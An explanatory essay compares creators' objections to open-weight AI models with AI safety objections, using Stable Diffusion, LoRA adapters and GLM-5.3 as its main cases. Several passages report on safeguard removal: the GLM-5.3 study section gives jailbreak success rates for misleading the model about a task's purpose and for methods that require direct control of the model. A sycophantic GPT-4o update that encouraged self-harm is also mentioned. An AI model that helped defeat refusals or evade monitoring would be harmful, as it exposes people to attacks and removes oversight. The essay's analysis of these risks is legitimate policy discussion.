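# Open-weight AI models: where creators' groups and AI safety advocates agree and divide

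## What open weights are and why two groups object to them

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how a model responds to the text or pictures a user gives it. A company that publishes them gives up most of its control because it cannot watch what people do with their copies or take the copies back. Meta's Llama models, R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek and the image generator Stable Diffusion are open-weight.

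Two groups with little else in common object to open-weight releases. Many artists, performers and writers object because companies built the models from creative work without asking, and because users can make the models copy a person's style, face or voice. Many people who work on the safety of advanced AI object because users can remove a model's safeguards. Open-source developers, civil-liberties groups and many academics defend open release. How far the two groups of objectors can act together depends on whether their complaints concern the same models.

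### Weights, training and LAION-5B

An image generator starts with random weights and produces static until it is trained. Stable Diffusion draws a picture from a written description, called a prompt. To train it, the developers' software added random noise to a compressed version of a captioned picture and had the model predict that noise, using the caption as a clue. The software then compared the prediction with the actual noise and adjusted the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the model can start from pure noise and remove noise until it has a picture that fits a prompt. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the technical notes that came with the weights, reports 431,000 rounds for the first version, with 2,048 pictures in each.

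The weights fit in a file of a few gigabytes, which is far too small to hold hundreds of millions of pictures. However, the developers did observe "some degree of memorization" of pictures that appeared more than once in the training data.

The pictures came through LAION-5B, a dataset from the German nonprofit LAION that pairs 5.85 billion images with captions. As Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe in *LAION-5B*, they started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and looked for images with alt text, the short description that screen readers read aloud to blind users. They then ran each pair through CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a picture and a text match, and threw out about 90 per cent of some 50 billion images. They did not ask the people who made the pictures for permission at any step. The published dataset contains web addresses, captions and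 scores but no pictures, so anyone who wants to train on it has to download the pictures from the sites that host them.

Schuhmann and colleagues strongly recommended using the dataset in its current form only for academic research. Stability AI, the British company behind Stable Diffusion, still released a model trained on it for which it allowed commercial use. Investigators later found links to child sexual abuse images in the dataset.

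### Closed, open-weight and open-source

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lists seven levels of access that developers give to their models. At the most restrictive level, nobody outside the company can use the model. At the next, people can use it only through an app, as with the image generator Midjourney. At the third, other software can call the model through a programming interface, as with Anthropic's Claude. Some companies also let customers adjust a model through that interface while the weights stay on the company's computers. All of these models are closed, because users don't get a copy of the weights as they do with an open-weight model.

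Open-source AI is a stricter standard than open weights. The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that maintains the usual definition of open-source software, requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must publish the weights and the full code, and must describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". Meta's Llama models don't meet this standard because their licence terms are restrictive and Meta doesn't release the training code. People still argue over the term, and many companies call any downloadable model open source.

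The distinction matters to creators because an open-weight release need not reveal whose work went into it, while the open-source standard requires the developer to disclose where the data came from. Artists could look themselves up in Stable Diffusion's training data because its developers had named the dataset. Much of the early anger fell on the company behind the model, even though it had disclosed more than its closed rivals.

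### The Stable Diffusion release

Researchers at the company Runway and at LMU Munich led the work on Stable Diffusion, with support from LAION and the research collective EleutherAI, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. The public release followed on 22 August 2022. A week later, in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) likened the model to OpenAI's DALL-E, with the crucial difference that "they released the whole thing". Anyone with a strong enough graphics card could run it at home.

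Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* set out a licence that allowed commercial use and made users responsible for using the model legally and ethically. The download included a filter to remove unwanted images, switched on by default. The company noted that users could readily adjust the filter's settings, and because it ran on their own machines, they could also remove it. In its September newsletter, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported that people had quickly built and released versions with no filter and were sharing pornographic images, some of real people. The licence prohibited various harmful uses, but Stability AI could not see what people did with the model on their own computers. In the model card, the developers had described the model as a research tool, "not fit for product use" without further safety measures.

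Unlike removing a filter, fine-tuning changes the model itself. The user trains it further on new examples, which changes its weights. Fine-tuning a whole model takes a lot of computing power and produces another file as large as the original. Most hobbyists instead use an adapter, often called a LoRA, after "low-rank adaptation".

An adapter leaves the original weights unchanged and stores a small correction to them. Suppose one block of the model is a table W of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, or a million numbers. The adapter's maker trains two thin tables, B with 1,000 rows and 8 columns and A with 8 rows and 1,000 columns. Their product, BA, is a correction of the same shape as W, but the two tables hold only 16,000 numbers. The model then runs with W + αBA, where α sets the strength of the effect. *LoRAShield* (2025) puts a typical adapter at about 100 megabytes, against more than 5 gigabytes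 for many full image models. Users can load several adapters at once, such as one for style and another for lighting.

People can train a LoRA adapter with only a small set of example pictures and share the file separately from the model, as *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) explains. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (2025) reviews uses of these adapters, including one that makes Stable Diffusion draw in the style of the comic strip Calvin and Hobbes.

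### The two complaints

Creators object first to the use of their work as training data. Karla Ortiz, an illustrator who works on major films, found her work in Stable Diffusion's dataset. In *Written Testimony of Karla Ortiz*, Ortiz (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee that companies use such work "without consent, credit, or compensation". Ben Brooks, head of public policy at Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, said at the same hearing, when asked, that it neither seeks creators' consent nor pays them. His answer is reported in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Senate IP Subcommittee's AI Hearing* by the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. Stability AI disputes that it needed permission. Brooks's *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* calls training a fair use of copyrighted work, and artists and the picture agency Getty Images have sued the company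 over the question.

The second half of the complaint is about the models' output. Greg Rutkowski, a Polish painter of fantasy scenes, became the standard example within a month of the release. *This artist is dominating AI-generated art. And he's not happy about it* (2022), an article in MIT Technology Review, reported that his name had appeared in about 93,000 prompts on a site that tracked Stable Diffusion's output, while Michelangelo's and Picasso's had each appeared in around 2,000 or fewer. One reason was that he added alt text to his pictures, which helped the model link his name to his style. His name also appeared thousands of times in prompts on Midjourney, a closed service that the article said was trained on the same dataset. Prompt counts show demand for a style but are weak evidence of lost income. Rutkowski's first worry was that searches for his name had begun to return pictures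 he had not painted.

Later that year Stability AI made it harder to imitate named artists. A user then trained an adapter on Rutkowski's style and posted it on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, with the note "This isn't perfect but it's close enough." The user offered to take it down if Rutkowski asked. Harrison Dupré pointed out in *Guy Puts Artist Back Into AI System* that removing it would not stop the next person from making another.

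Copyright gives artists little help here because it has generally not covered style. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) traces many artists' concerns to the use of their style and likeness without consent. It adds that voice actors have resisted unlimited use of their voices because it directly reduces their income. A digital replica, a realistic computer-made version of an identifiable person's voice or appearance, raises the same objection even if the person owns no copyright in anything the model used.

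AI safety advocates worry about severe harm from advanced AI, including large-scale misuse and loss of human control. Whose pictures a company trained on has no direct bearing on that concern. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) summarize the objection in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, writing that people can modify open-weight models arbitrarily, use them without oversight and spread them irreversibly. A closed model's maker can screen requests, ban a user or repair a fault. In April 2025, for instance, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and the company restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

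Governments can also cut off access to closed models. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department placed export controls on two new closed models from Anthropic, Mythos and Fable, "essentially forcing them offline", as Duncan (2026) reported in The Washington Post. If the models' weights had been open, the order could not have deleted the copies people had already downloaded.

But users can trick closed models into harmful answers too, and sites that host open models can take them down, which deters casual wrongdoers if not determined ones. An image generator is also a mild case by safety advocates' standards. They worry about a far more capable model being released the same way, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones.

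### The camps and their dissenters

Three loose camps have formed around these complaints, and none is unanimous. Creator advocates are the unions, guilds, rights-holder groups and campaigns that speak for artists, performers, writers and musicians. PetaPixel's *Stability AI Boss Admits to Using 'Billions' of Images Without Consent* (2023) reported that Ortiz said she would never consent to AI training on her work. The artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst instead began building tools for opting out, which assume that training on everyone else's work will continue. Other creators use open models in their own work.

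The AI safety advocates include Casper and colleagues, a group that includes staff of the Center for AI Safety and the UK's AI Security Institute and a co-author from Hugging Face, the largest host of open models. They say open weights spread power more widely and make independent safety research possible.

Openness advocates, who defend the release of weights, range from companies to civil-liberties groups. In September 2022, Representative Anna Eshoo asked the White House to restrict models like Stable Diffusion. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, replied with *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022). Brooks, an openness advocate, conceded that open models pose "unique challenges" for preventing misuse. The security expert Bruce Schneier wants more openness than most companies offer. His *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*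 (2024) argues that the training data is a model's real source code, and that a model released without it is open in name only.

### Four models

Sorting models by whether the developer had a licence for the training data and whether the weights are open shows where the complaints overlap. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney were both trained on unlicensed data, but only Stable Diffusion has open weights. A hypothetical studio that pays illustrators for every picture it trains on would have a licensed model, and could either publish the weights or keep them private.

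| Model | Creators: work used without consent | Creators: copies of a style, face or voice | Safety advocates: no monitoring, no recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlicensed data, open weights (Stable Diffusion) | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Unlicensed data, closed weights (Midjourney) | Applies | Applies, though the company can block requests | Does not apply |
| Licensed data, open weights (the studio posts its model) | Does not apply | Can return through adapters | Applies |
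| Licensed data, closed weights (the studio keeps its model) | Does not apply | Applies only as far as the studio permits copying | Does not apply |

Both groups' complaints apply in full only to the first row. Keeping Midjourney's weights private permanently would do nothing for an illustrator whose portfolio helped train it. If the studio pays every illustrator generously and then releases its model's weights, a safety advocate would have the same objection as with Stable Diffusion. The two groups would therefore want different laws. A duty to license training data would cover the first two rows, and a limit on releasing weights would cover the first and third.

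The third row is worse for creators than the payment suggests. The studio's illustrators have agreed to training, but a stranger can still fit the model with an adapter that copies a painter who never agreed to anything. The illustrators who did agree also have little control, because consent to training is, as Hutiri and colleagues observe, a single yes or no, with no say over how, where or for how long people use the model. The studio could at least retire a closed model when the licence ran out. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall the copies, so an illustrator who wants to withdraw faces the same problem that safety advocates describe.

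## The arguments for and against open release

AI safety advocates argue against open release partly because nobody can recall published weights. The same is true of textbooks, so this proves little by itself. They add that users can remove a model's safeguards, that its developer cannot see what users do with it, and that for some kinds of harm attackers would outpace defenders. Openness advocates mostly accept the points about safeguards and monitoring. They dispute that attackers would outpace defenders, and they ask how much harm a release makes possible beyond what people can already do.

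### Safeguards and monitoring

Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM series of language models, launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Baptista and Chen report in a news story on the launch that the company trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added separate systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Someone who downloads the weights can leave out the screening and monitoring. The trained refusals come with the weights, but further training can weaken them.

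*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a paper from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, cites research in which users unintentionally damaged a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it, often without standard tests detecting the change. Licence terms don't make up for weakened safeguards. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its Llama models, but people working for the Chinese military allegedly used them anyway.

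Monitoring can deter attackers even when it doesn't stop them. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe, a former AI security lead at Meta, argues that attackers who talked a closed model into helping them still had to fear the provider's logs, which might later expose their methods, goals and targets. He thinks this fear limited attackers' use of the best models until Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. The claim is hard to check because attackers who were deterred leave no record. There is some evidence of attackers using open tools, though. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

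Creators also have a reason to want logs, which can show whether a model reproduced their work. In The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, a magistrate judge ordered the company in November 2025 to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with users' identities removed, so that the newspaper could look for copies of its articles. If someone uses an open-weight model on a home computer to copy an illustrator's style, no company has such records for the illustrator to request.

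### Attack and defence

Openness advocates often cite Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers. Anyone can read its code, and a large community finds and fixes its faults. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some experts expect open models to benefit from the same kind of scrutiny. The comparison is imperfect because nobody can yet read a model's weights line by line, as programmers read Linux code to find and correct faults, and a person who wants the faulty version of a model can keep it.

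A better argument for open release is that defenders use open models too. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked the model host Hugging Face. Hugging Face then relied on an open model to analyse the attack, because questions about it triggered closed models' security filters. *when guardrails go wrong*, an essay from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites the episode as a clear example of open models making defence easier. The episode shows at least that filters can obstruct honest users. A closed model for vetted security teams would also have solved the problem, but only for the teams the vendor admitted.

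A tool that finds bugs in software helps whoever acts faster. Once a program's maintainers fix a bug, it stays fixed for everyone who installs the update, so a burst of bug-finding can leave software safer. In *a year to fix security*, jyn thinks AI can now find and fix bugs quickly enough, and that the hard part is getting the fixes onto people's machines. In ChinaTalk's *cyber apocalypse now*, Saxe discusses why AI has so far favoured defenders, despite the alarm over GLM-5.2.

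That advantage depends partly on a head start. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on its narrow hacking tasks as Opus 4.6, a closed Anthropic model from four months earlier. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also found the two models similar in hacking ability. Defenders with access to the best closed models therefore had about four months to fix the vulnerabilities those models could find before anyone could download a similarly capable one.

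In July 2026, replying to an industry letter in favour of open weights, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a dangerous virus into a weapon. People can't be patched like software, so defenders would then have to develop, test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine, which takes years even in the best case. This is a forecast about future models. An attacker would also need laboratory skill and time, and people disagree over how far a model could make up for a lack of either. But if Amodei is right, waiting for evidence of harm is a much worse policy for biology than for software, because one successful attack could be a catastrophe and the weights would already be widely copied.

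Creators, like people exposed to a biological threat, can't fix their vulnerabilities as easily as software developers can, although the harm they face is far smaller. A narrator can't change her voice after somebody clones it. Researchers at the University of Chicago built Glaze, a free tool that subtly alters a picture before the artist posts it, so that a model trained on the picture learns the wrong style. It can't protect pictures that companies have already collected.

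### Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3

The most detailed test of the safety case so far concerns hacking. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared Z.ai's model with Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model from their employer, Anthropic. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April but judged it too dangerous for general release. It instead gave access to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

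The researchers ran the models in isolated systems, against targets that existed only for the test. In the ExploitBench benchmark, a model receives a known bug in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code and must build a complete exploit, a program that uses the bug to take control. In the other benchmark, the model has to take over open-source programs. In the blog post *Open weights, no brakes*, Vonk (2026), who usually argues for running models at home, compared Anthropic's results with figures that CAISI had published twelve days earlier.

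| Test | What counted | GLM-5.3 | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, run by Anthropic | Complete exploits, over all attempts | 50 of 410 | 56 of 410 (Mythos Preview) |
| Binary Exploitation, run by Anthropic | Full control of the program | 4% | 6% (Mythos Preview) |
| ExploitBench, run by CAISI | Best of three attempts, with partial credit | 61.1% | 100% (best US score) |
| ExploitGym, run by CAISI | Best of three attempts, with partial credit | 9.4% | 44.4% (best US score) |

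Anthropic's figures make GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview look almost equal, and the gap of six successes in 410 attempts could easily be due to chance. CAISI's figures put GLM-5.3 about four months behind on a combined measure. Much of the difference comes from the choice of comparison model. CAISI compared GLM-5.3 with the best American result, while Anthropic compared it with Mythos Preview, which was already five months old. A model four months behind in August would be roughly level with the best models of April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

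The attacks needed little human help. One researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, turned a known Chrome bug into a working attack for about $20 of computing. The security firm Irregular later tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that the model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

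The study's results on refusals are the most relevant to open weights. GLM-5.3 refuses an outright request to attack a critical system. Fasano and colleagues tested three ways around that refusal in a simulated world, trying each variant 50 times. Misleading the model about the purpose of the task worked 64 per cent of the time. Two methods that require direct control of the model worked 92 and 100 per cent of the time. Nothing they tried worked on Claude models with safeguards in place. The comparison somewhat favours Claude, because Anthropic's customers cannot use the methods that require direct control. It is still the right comparison for a decision about release, because publishing the weights gives strangers that control.

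Critics first questioned Anthropic's motive, since it sells closed models and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. Vonk warns that anyone who takes Anthropic's study as proof that closed models are better is "buying the reasoning of a party that profits from it commercially". CAISI and Anthropic both tested the American models with safeguards switched off, so Vonk thinks the comparison mostly shows who gets access to an unguarded version. Z.ai argues in Baptista and Chen's story that smaller security teams and open-source software developers should have advanced defensive tools too. Fasano and colleagues accept that defenders can benefit.

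Anthropic's financial interest does not show that its findings are wrong, however. A government agency and an outside firm also found that GLM-5.3 was the strongest open model they had tested for hacking. jyn, who had published a similar warning before Anthropic did, noted that interest and agreed with the company anyway.

A more serious objection is that success in a test system is not an attack on anyone. Lambert, an AI researcher who often writes about open models, claimed that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos with open weights in April. Lambert reasoned that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold and that little had changed more than a month after its release. Then came what people called Black October, a run of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software, alongside reports of hacks. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber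 risks?*, written a few weeks after the original claim, Lambert (2026) still largely stands by the claim but is "nervous about it", and doubts that "fine" is the right word for an expensive and turbulent period of repairs.

Black October doesn't settle the argument, because the disclosures alone don't show how many attackers used an open model. A disclosed vulnerability is a fault that somebody found and reported, and defenders with closed models had already been finding them by the thousand. Lambert also points out that a bug is only one stage of an attack. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from a Firefox user's computer, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit the page.

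None of this applies to image generators. A rule against releasing models with GLM-5.3's hacking ability would leave Stable Diffusion and every adapter on Civitai available.

### Marginal risk, applied to a cloned voice

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, gave openness advocates an influential reply to their critics. It proposes judging a release by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what closed models and older tools already make possible. It sets out six steps for assessing that risk.

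Suppose a company wants to publish a model that can copy any voice from a short recording. Someone assessing the risk starts by naming a specific threat, such as a scammer who phones a couple in their daughter's voice and asks for bail money. The assessor next works out how much of this risk exists without open models. Scammers ran the same fraud before AI by sobbing or mumbling on the phone, and closed services already sell voice cloning. The assessor then lists existing defences. The parents can call their daughter back, the bank can delay a large transfer, and fraud is a crime whatever tool the caller used.

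In the fourth step, the assessor looks for evidence that open release would make things worse. Closed services are misused too. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls in an imitation of President Biden's voice, which somebody had made with the closed service ElevenLabs. Bloomberg reported that ElevenLabs then suspended the account. It could not have cut off someone running a copy of the weights at home, so the added risk comes mainly from swindlers whom a closed service would refuse, ban or help to trace. Fifth, the assessor considers how easily people could defend themselves against this added risk, for instance if banks stopped accepting a voice as proof of identity. Last, the assessor states the assumptions behind the assessment. One might be that swindlers lack good tools, when in fact they lack time or phone numbers. Open release adds a good deal of risk if closed services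 check their customers carefully, but little if they sell to anyone with a bank card.

Kapoor and colleagues used the steps to examine earlier research on misuse, including hacking and biological weapons, and found too little evidence to say how much risk open models added. Some studies had shown that a model could give dangerous help but had not checked whether a search engine could give it too. Developers have since begun to run such comparisons. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues trained the model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, to see what someone determined to misuse it might achieve. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that the altered model performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, slightly better than other open models.

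The choice of baseline can decide how much marginal risk a release appears to add. Kapoor and colleagues start from a world without open models. A company that instead compares its new model with the open models already on the internet can nearly always report that it adds little risk, but many small additions can amount to a large one. The baseline has also moved quickly. Uren (2026) writes in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that by June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an alliance of five English-speaking countries, believed that AI's offensive hacking abilities could no longer be confined to well-meaning users. Someone who accepts that will see little marginal risk in the next release, however much risk the earlier ones added.

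Anthropic's GLM-5.3 study measured how well the model could attack, so it is strong evidence about ability but weak evidence about how many more attacks would follow.

The six steps of the marginal risk framework do not cover consent, so they don't address the objection of a narrator who never agreed to let a company train on her audiobooks. Her objection would stand even if the release led to no extra fraud and she lost no work, just as a patient can object to a harmless experiment that doctors performed on her without asking. The framework is more useful for assessing her fear of losing jobs. If publishers can already clone narrators through a closed service, she may lose few additional jobs to an open model. She could reply that one company's wrong does not excuse another's, but that is again an argument about consent.

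### Research that needs the weights

Some safety researchers defend open release because their own work depends on it. To find out why a model refuses a request or gives a false answer, they often have to examine the numbers inside it as it runs, which a company's app does not show. Stella Biderman, who heads the research collective EleutherAI and co-wrote the marginal-risk paper, led the work on Pythia, a set of 16 language models released in 2023. Her team published 154 snapshots of each model from different points in its training so that outsiders could study how its abilities developed. Researchers who test whether safeguards survive tampering also need models they can modify.

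That is a strong argument for releasing some models, but a weaker one for releasing the most capable. A company could let vetted researchers examine a dangerous model on its own computers. But the company would then decide who gets to examine and criticize its model.

Creators also benefit from research on open models. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered near-copies of about a hundred training pictures from Stable Diffusion. The public weights and dataset made that work much easier to check and repeat. Glaze's developers also used publicly released image models to work out how to alter a picture. If every image model were closed, artists would find it harder to prove what a model was trained on, unless the law forced companies to disclose it.

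### Who would hold the power

According to *Media Monitor*, Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. But she was also the lead author of *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), which argued that the risks of releasing some future models could outweigh the benefits.

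If a few companies own all the best models, they decide who may use them, at what price and for what purposes, and a government can pressure those companies. The American export controls that forced Mythos and Fable offline in June 2026 show how suddenly access can end. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, an essay in the Journal of Democracy, presents open-weight models as the only thing that lets activists fight authoritarianism. A dissident can run such a model without revealing anything to a company, but the dissident's government can download it too. Amodei also fears authoritarian power, and thinks the most dangerous model may be one that a state trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. Rules about publishing weights would not affect such a model.

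David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West doubt that openness spreads power very far. In *Open (For Business)* (2023) they argue that a small firm with free weights still needs computing power, data, labour and a route to customers, and that large companies control much of all four. Free tools can strengthen that control. Meta created PyTorch and Google created TensorFlow, both widely used to build AI, and what outside developers make with them fits easily into the companies' own systems. Companies can also use the language of openness to argue for lighter regulation.

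The success of Z.ai and DeepSeek since then has weakened this argument, because their free models give customers an alternative to the American companies. But users still depend on hardware. GLM-5.3's weights fill 141 files and need data-centre equipment, as Vonk notes, so most users would have to rent computers. Stable Diffusion, which runs on a home graphics card, is a much better example of a model that puts power in ordinary people's hands.

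Creators worry about concentrated power too, since a few AI companies could dictate terms to them. But some would rather deal with a few companies than with thousands of strangers, because a company can buy a licence or pay damages. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated copies. The same year Universal Music settled its lawsuit against the AI music company Udio and licensed its recordings for a new service that would keep users' songs inside a "walled garden". Udio could not guarantee that if anyone could download its model and run it elsewhere.

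Large rights holders gain most from such an arrangement. Universal can refuse a poor offer and go to court. An illustrator without a publisher has much less leverage. If only three or four companies buy pictures for training, she may have to take what they offer, so concentrated power is a problem for her even when the companies ask permission.

### Ethicists on both sides

Academics who study the ethics of AI divide over openness partly because they start from different people's interests. Harry Jiang, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, some of them working artists, started with the artists whose pictures companies had used. In *AI Art and its Impact on Artists* (2023), they documented lost income, damaged reputations and plagiarism. They called for regulation requiring organisations to disclose their training data, and for tools to help artists keep their work out of it.

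A developer could meet both demands and still publish its weights. An artist who agrees with Jiang and colleagues can therefore object to Stable Diffusion's use of her work without objecting to open release.

For an earlier paper, *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source* (2022), Widder, Dawn Nafus, Laura Dabbish and James Herbsleb interviewed contributors to an open-source deepfake project. The contributors worried about misuse, but open-source licences let people use software for any purpose, so they felt they had little control over what others did with theirs. Some also regarded the technology as inevitable. An artist who asks such a project to stop people copying her face will probably get sympathy but little help.

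Other academics give more weight to the people who could use an open model. The marginal-risk paper, whose co-authors include the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, credits open models with spreading decision-making power, supporting research and making AI more transparent. Seger also speaks of treating the technology as a public good. Creators can reply that a public library buys its books, whereas Stability AI paid none of the illustrators whose pictures it used. Free access for users does not settle who should pay the people who supplied the material, though this does not show that weights should stay private.

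### Release in tiers

Many experts now favour staged release, in which a model starts out closed and becomes more accessible as evidence of its safety grows. OpenAI tried an early version in 2019, when it released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November, smallest first, and watched for misuse. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system for advanced models, in which developers would open a model only when they had credible evidence that they could manage the risks. Safety institutes and other evaluators would define the thresholds and assess the models, while governments would enforce the rules and prepare for misuse.

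Özcan and colleagues argue that the present system depends too much on each company's judgement. One developer can hold back a model as too dangerous while another publishes a similar one after minimal evaluation. Meta, for example, released its most advanced models of early 2025 without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework. They also object to treating all open models alike. Among the ten most-downloaded text models on Hugging Face, some were about 400 times larger than others, and a rule that suited the largest would make little sense for the smallest.

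Z.ai tried the idea on a small scale with GLM-5.3. It gave selected security partners access first, in controlled environments, and held the weights back for two weeks while it completed its safety evaluation. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, another DeepLearning.AI article, explains that Z.ai had trained the model with rewards for finding security flaws, and that its skill at building exploits then grew far more than the company intended. The model more than doubled its predecessor's score on ExploitBench. Z.ai released the weights anyway, and a month later Anthropic reported how often the model's refusals failed. Tiered release offers little protection unless a bad result can stop a model from moving to wider release.

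The final tier also differs from the others because a developer can withdraw a model from security partners but not from the public. Evaluators would have to predict what people might do with the weights years later, using methods that nobody has invented yet. Amodei wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, but admits that testing would have to be global to work and would need China's cooperation. His version would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities, which partly answers the worry that testing would favour rich companies.

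An image generator like Stable Diffusion would probably pass under such a system, since it cannot write an exploit or help anyone make a virus. Amodei's tests would cover cyber, biological and alignment risks, but not whose pictures a company trained on. Özcan and colleagues assign roles to actors ranging from developers and investors to security agencies, but not to artists or rights holders. Creator advocates could ask for a further condition, that a developer prove it has licences for its training data before it publishes the weights.

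## What the groups have signed

No major public statement has asked developers to prove that they hold licences for their training data before they publish a model's weights. Openness advocates have signed letters about who may download a model, and creator advocates have signed letters about whose work was used to train it, but neither group's letters address the other's subject. In March 2026 a performers' union and many AI safety advocates signed the same declaration, but it mentions neither open weights nor copyright. Four months later, when the American government was considering action against Chinese open-weight models, hundreds of companies took a public position, but no creators' union or guild is known to have joined or opposed them.

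### Statements on openness and on training

In 2023, as governments prepared for the first international summit on AI safety, more than 1,800 people signed the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* from Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser. They accepted that people can abuse openly available models, but argued that the same is true of closed ones and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They wanted more independent research and lower barriers for new developers. They said they differed on how developers should manage and release open-source AI.

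The signatories included the heads of Mozilla and the French AI company Mistral, a lawyer from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, and Bruce Schneier, who wants developers to disclose their training data. Stella Biderman and Alondra Nelson, who later co-wrote the marginal-risk paper, also signed, as did Catherine Stihler of Creative Commons, which writes licences for people who want to share their work freely, and two people from LAION, whose dataset trained Stable Diffusion. The signatories called repeatedly for transparency but did not ask developers to disclose their training data, get permission to use it or pay for it.

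The best-known creators' statement came a year later from Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who had founded an AI music company and then run the audio division of Stability AI. Akers (2024) reported in *Artists Amoako Boafo, Hans Haacke and Deborah Butterfield among thousands to sign* that Newton-Rex left in 2023 because Stability AI used copyrighted work without licences and called this fair use. Publishing weights was not part of his stated objection. His one-sentence statement calls the unlicensed use of creative works to train generative AI "a major, unjust threat to the livelihoods of the people behind those works" and says it "must not be permitted".

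About 20,000 people had signed within days, among them the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro and all five members of Radiohead. Publishers Weekly's *Unethical AI Training Harms Creators and Society, Argues AI Pioneer* later put the total at nearly 50,000. CISAC, an international confederation, signed on behalf of 227 authors' societies. Other signatories included Universal Music Group and SAG-AFTRA, the American union for screen actors, voice performers and broadcasters, according to TechRadar's *Kevin Bacon, Julianne Moore, Thom Yorke, and 10K+ creators sign warning*. The Authors Guild (2024) presented the statement as a call for regulators to make AI companies license the works they train on.

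The sentence applies to both Stable Diffusion and ChatGPT. A law based on it would stop a developer from publishing or selling a model trained on unlicensed novels, but would allow an open-weight model trained on licensed ones. People who sign it therefore take no position on whether weights should be public.

Newton-Rex also objected to a British proposal that would have let AI companies use any work unless its owner declined. He told The Guardian that he had run such opt-out schemes for AI companies, and that most people who could have opted out never noticed even the best of them. Open weights make this worse, because an artist who finds out late cannot get downloaded copies of the model withdrawn.

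In January 2026 the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of unions, trade groups and creators, launched the "Stealing Isn't Innovation" campaign. IPWatchdog's *Creators Launch Campaign to Counter Big Tech's Alleged AI Copyright Theft* reports that nearly 800 people backed it, including members of R.E.M. and Bonnie Raitt. Andrea Bartz, the lead plaintiff in the lawsuit that Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, also backed it. No Film School's *Stealing Isn't Innovation* lists SAG-AFTRA, the Writers Guild of America and the Recording Industry Association of America among the organisations involved.

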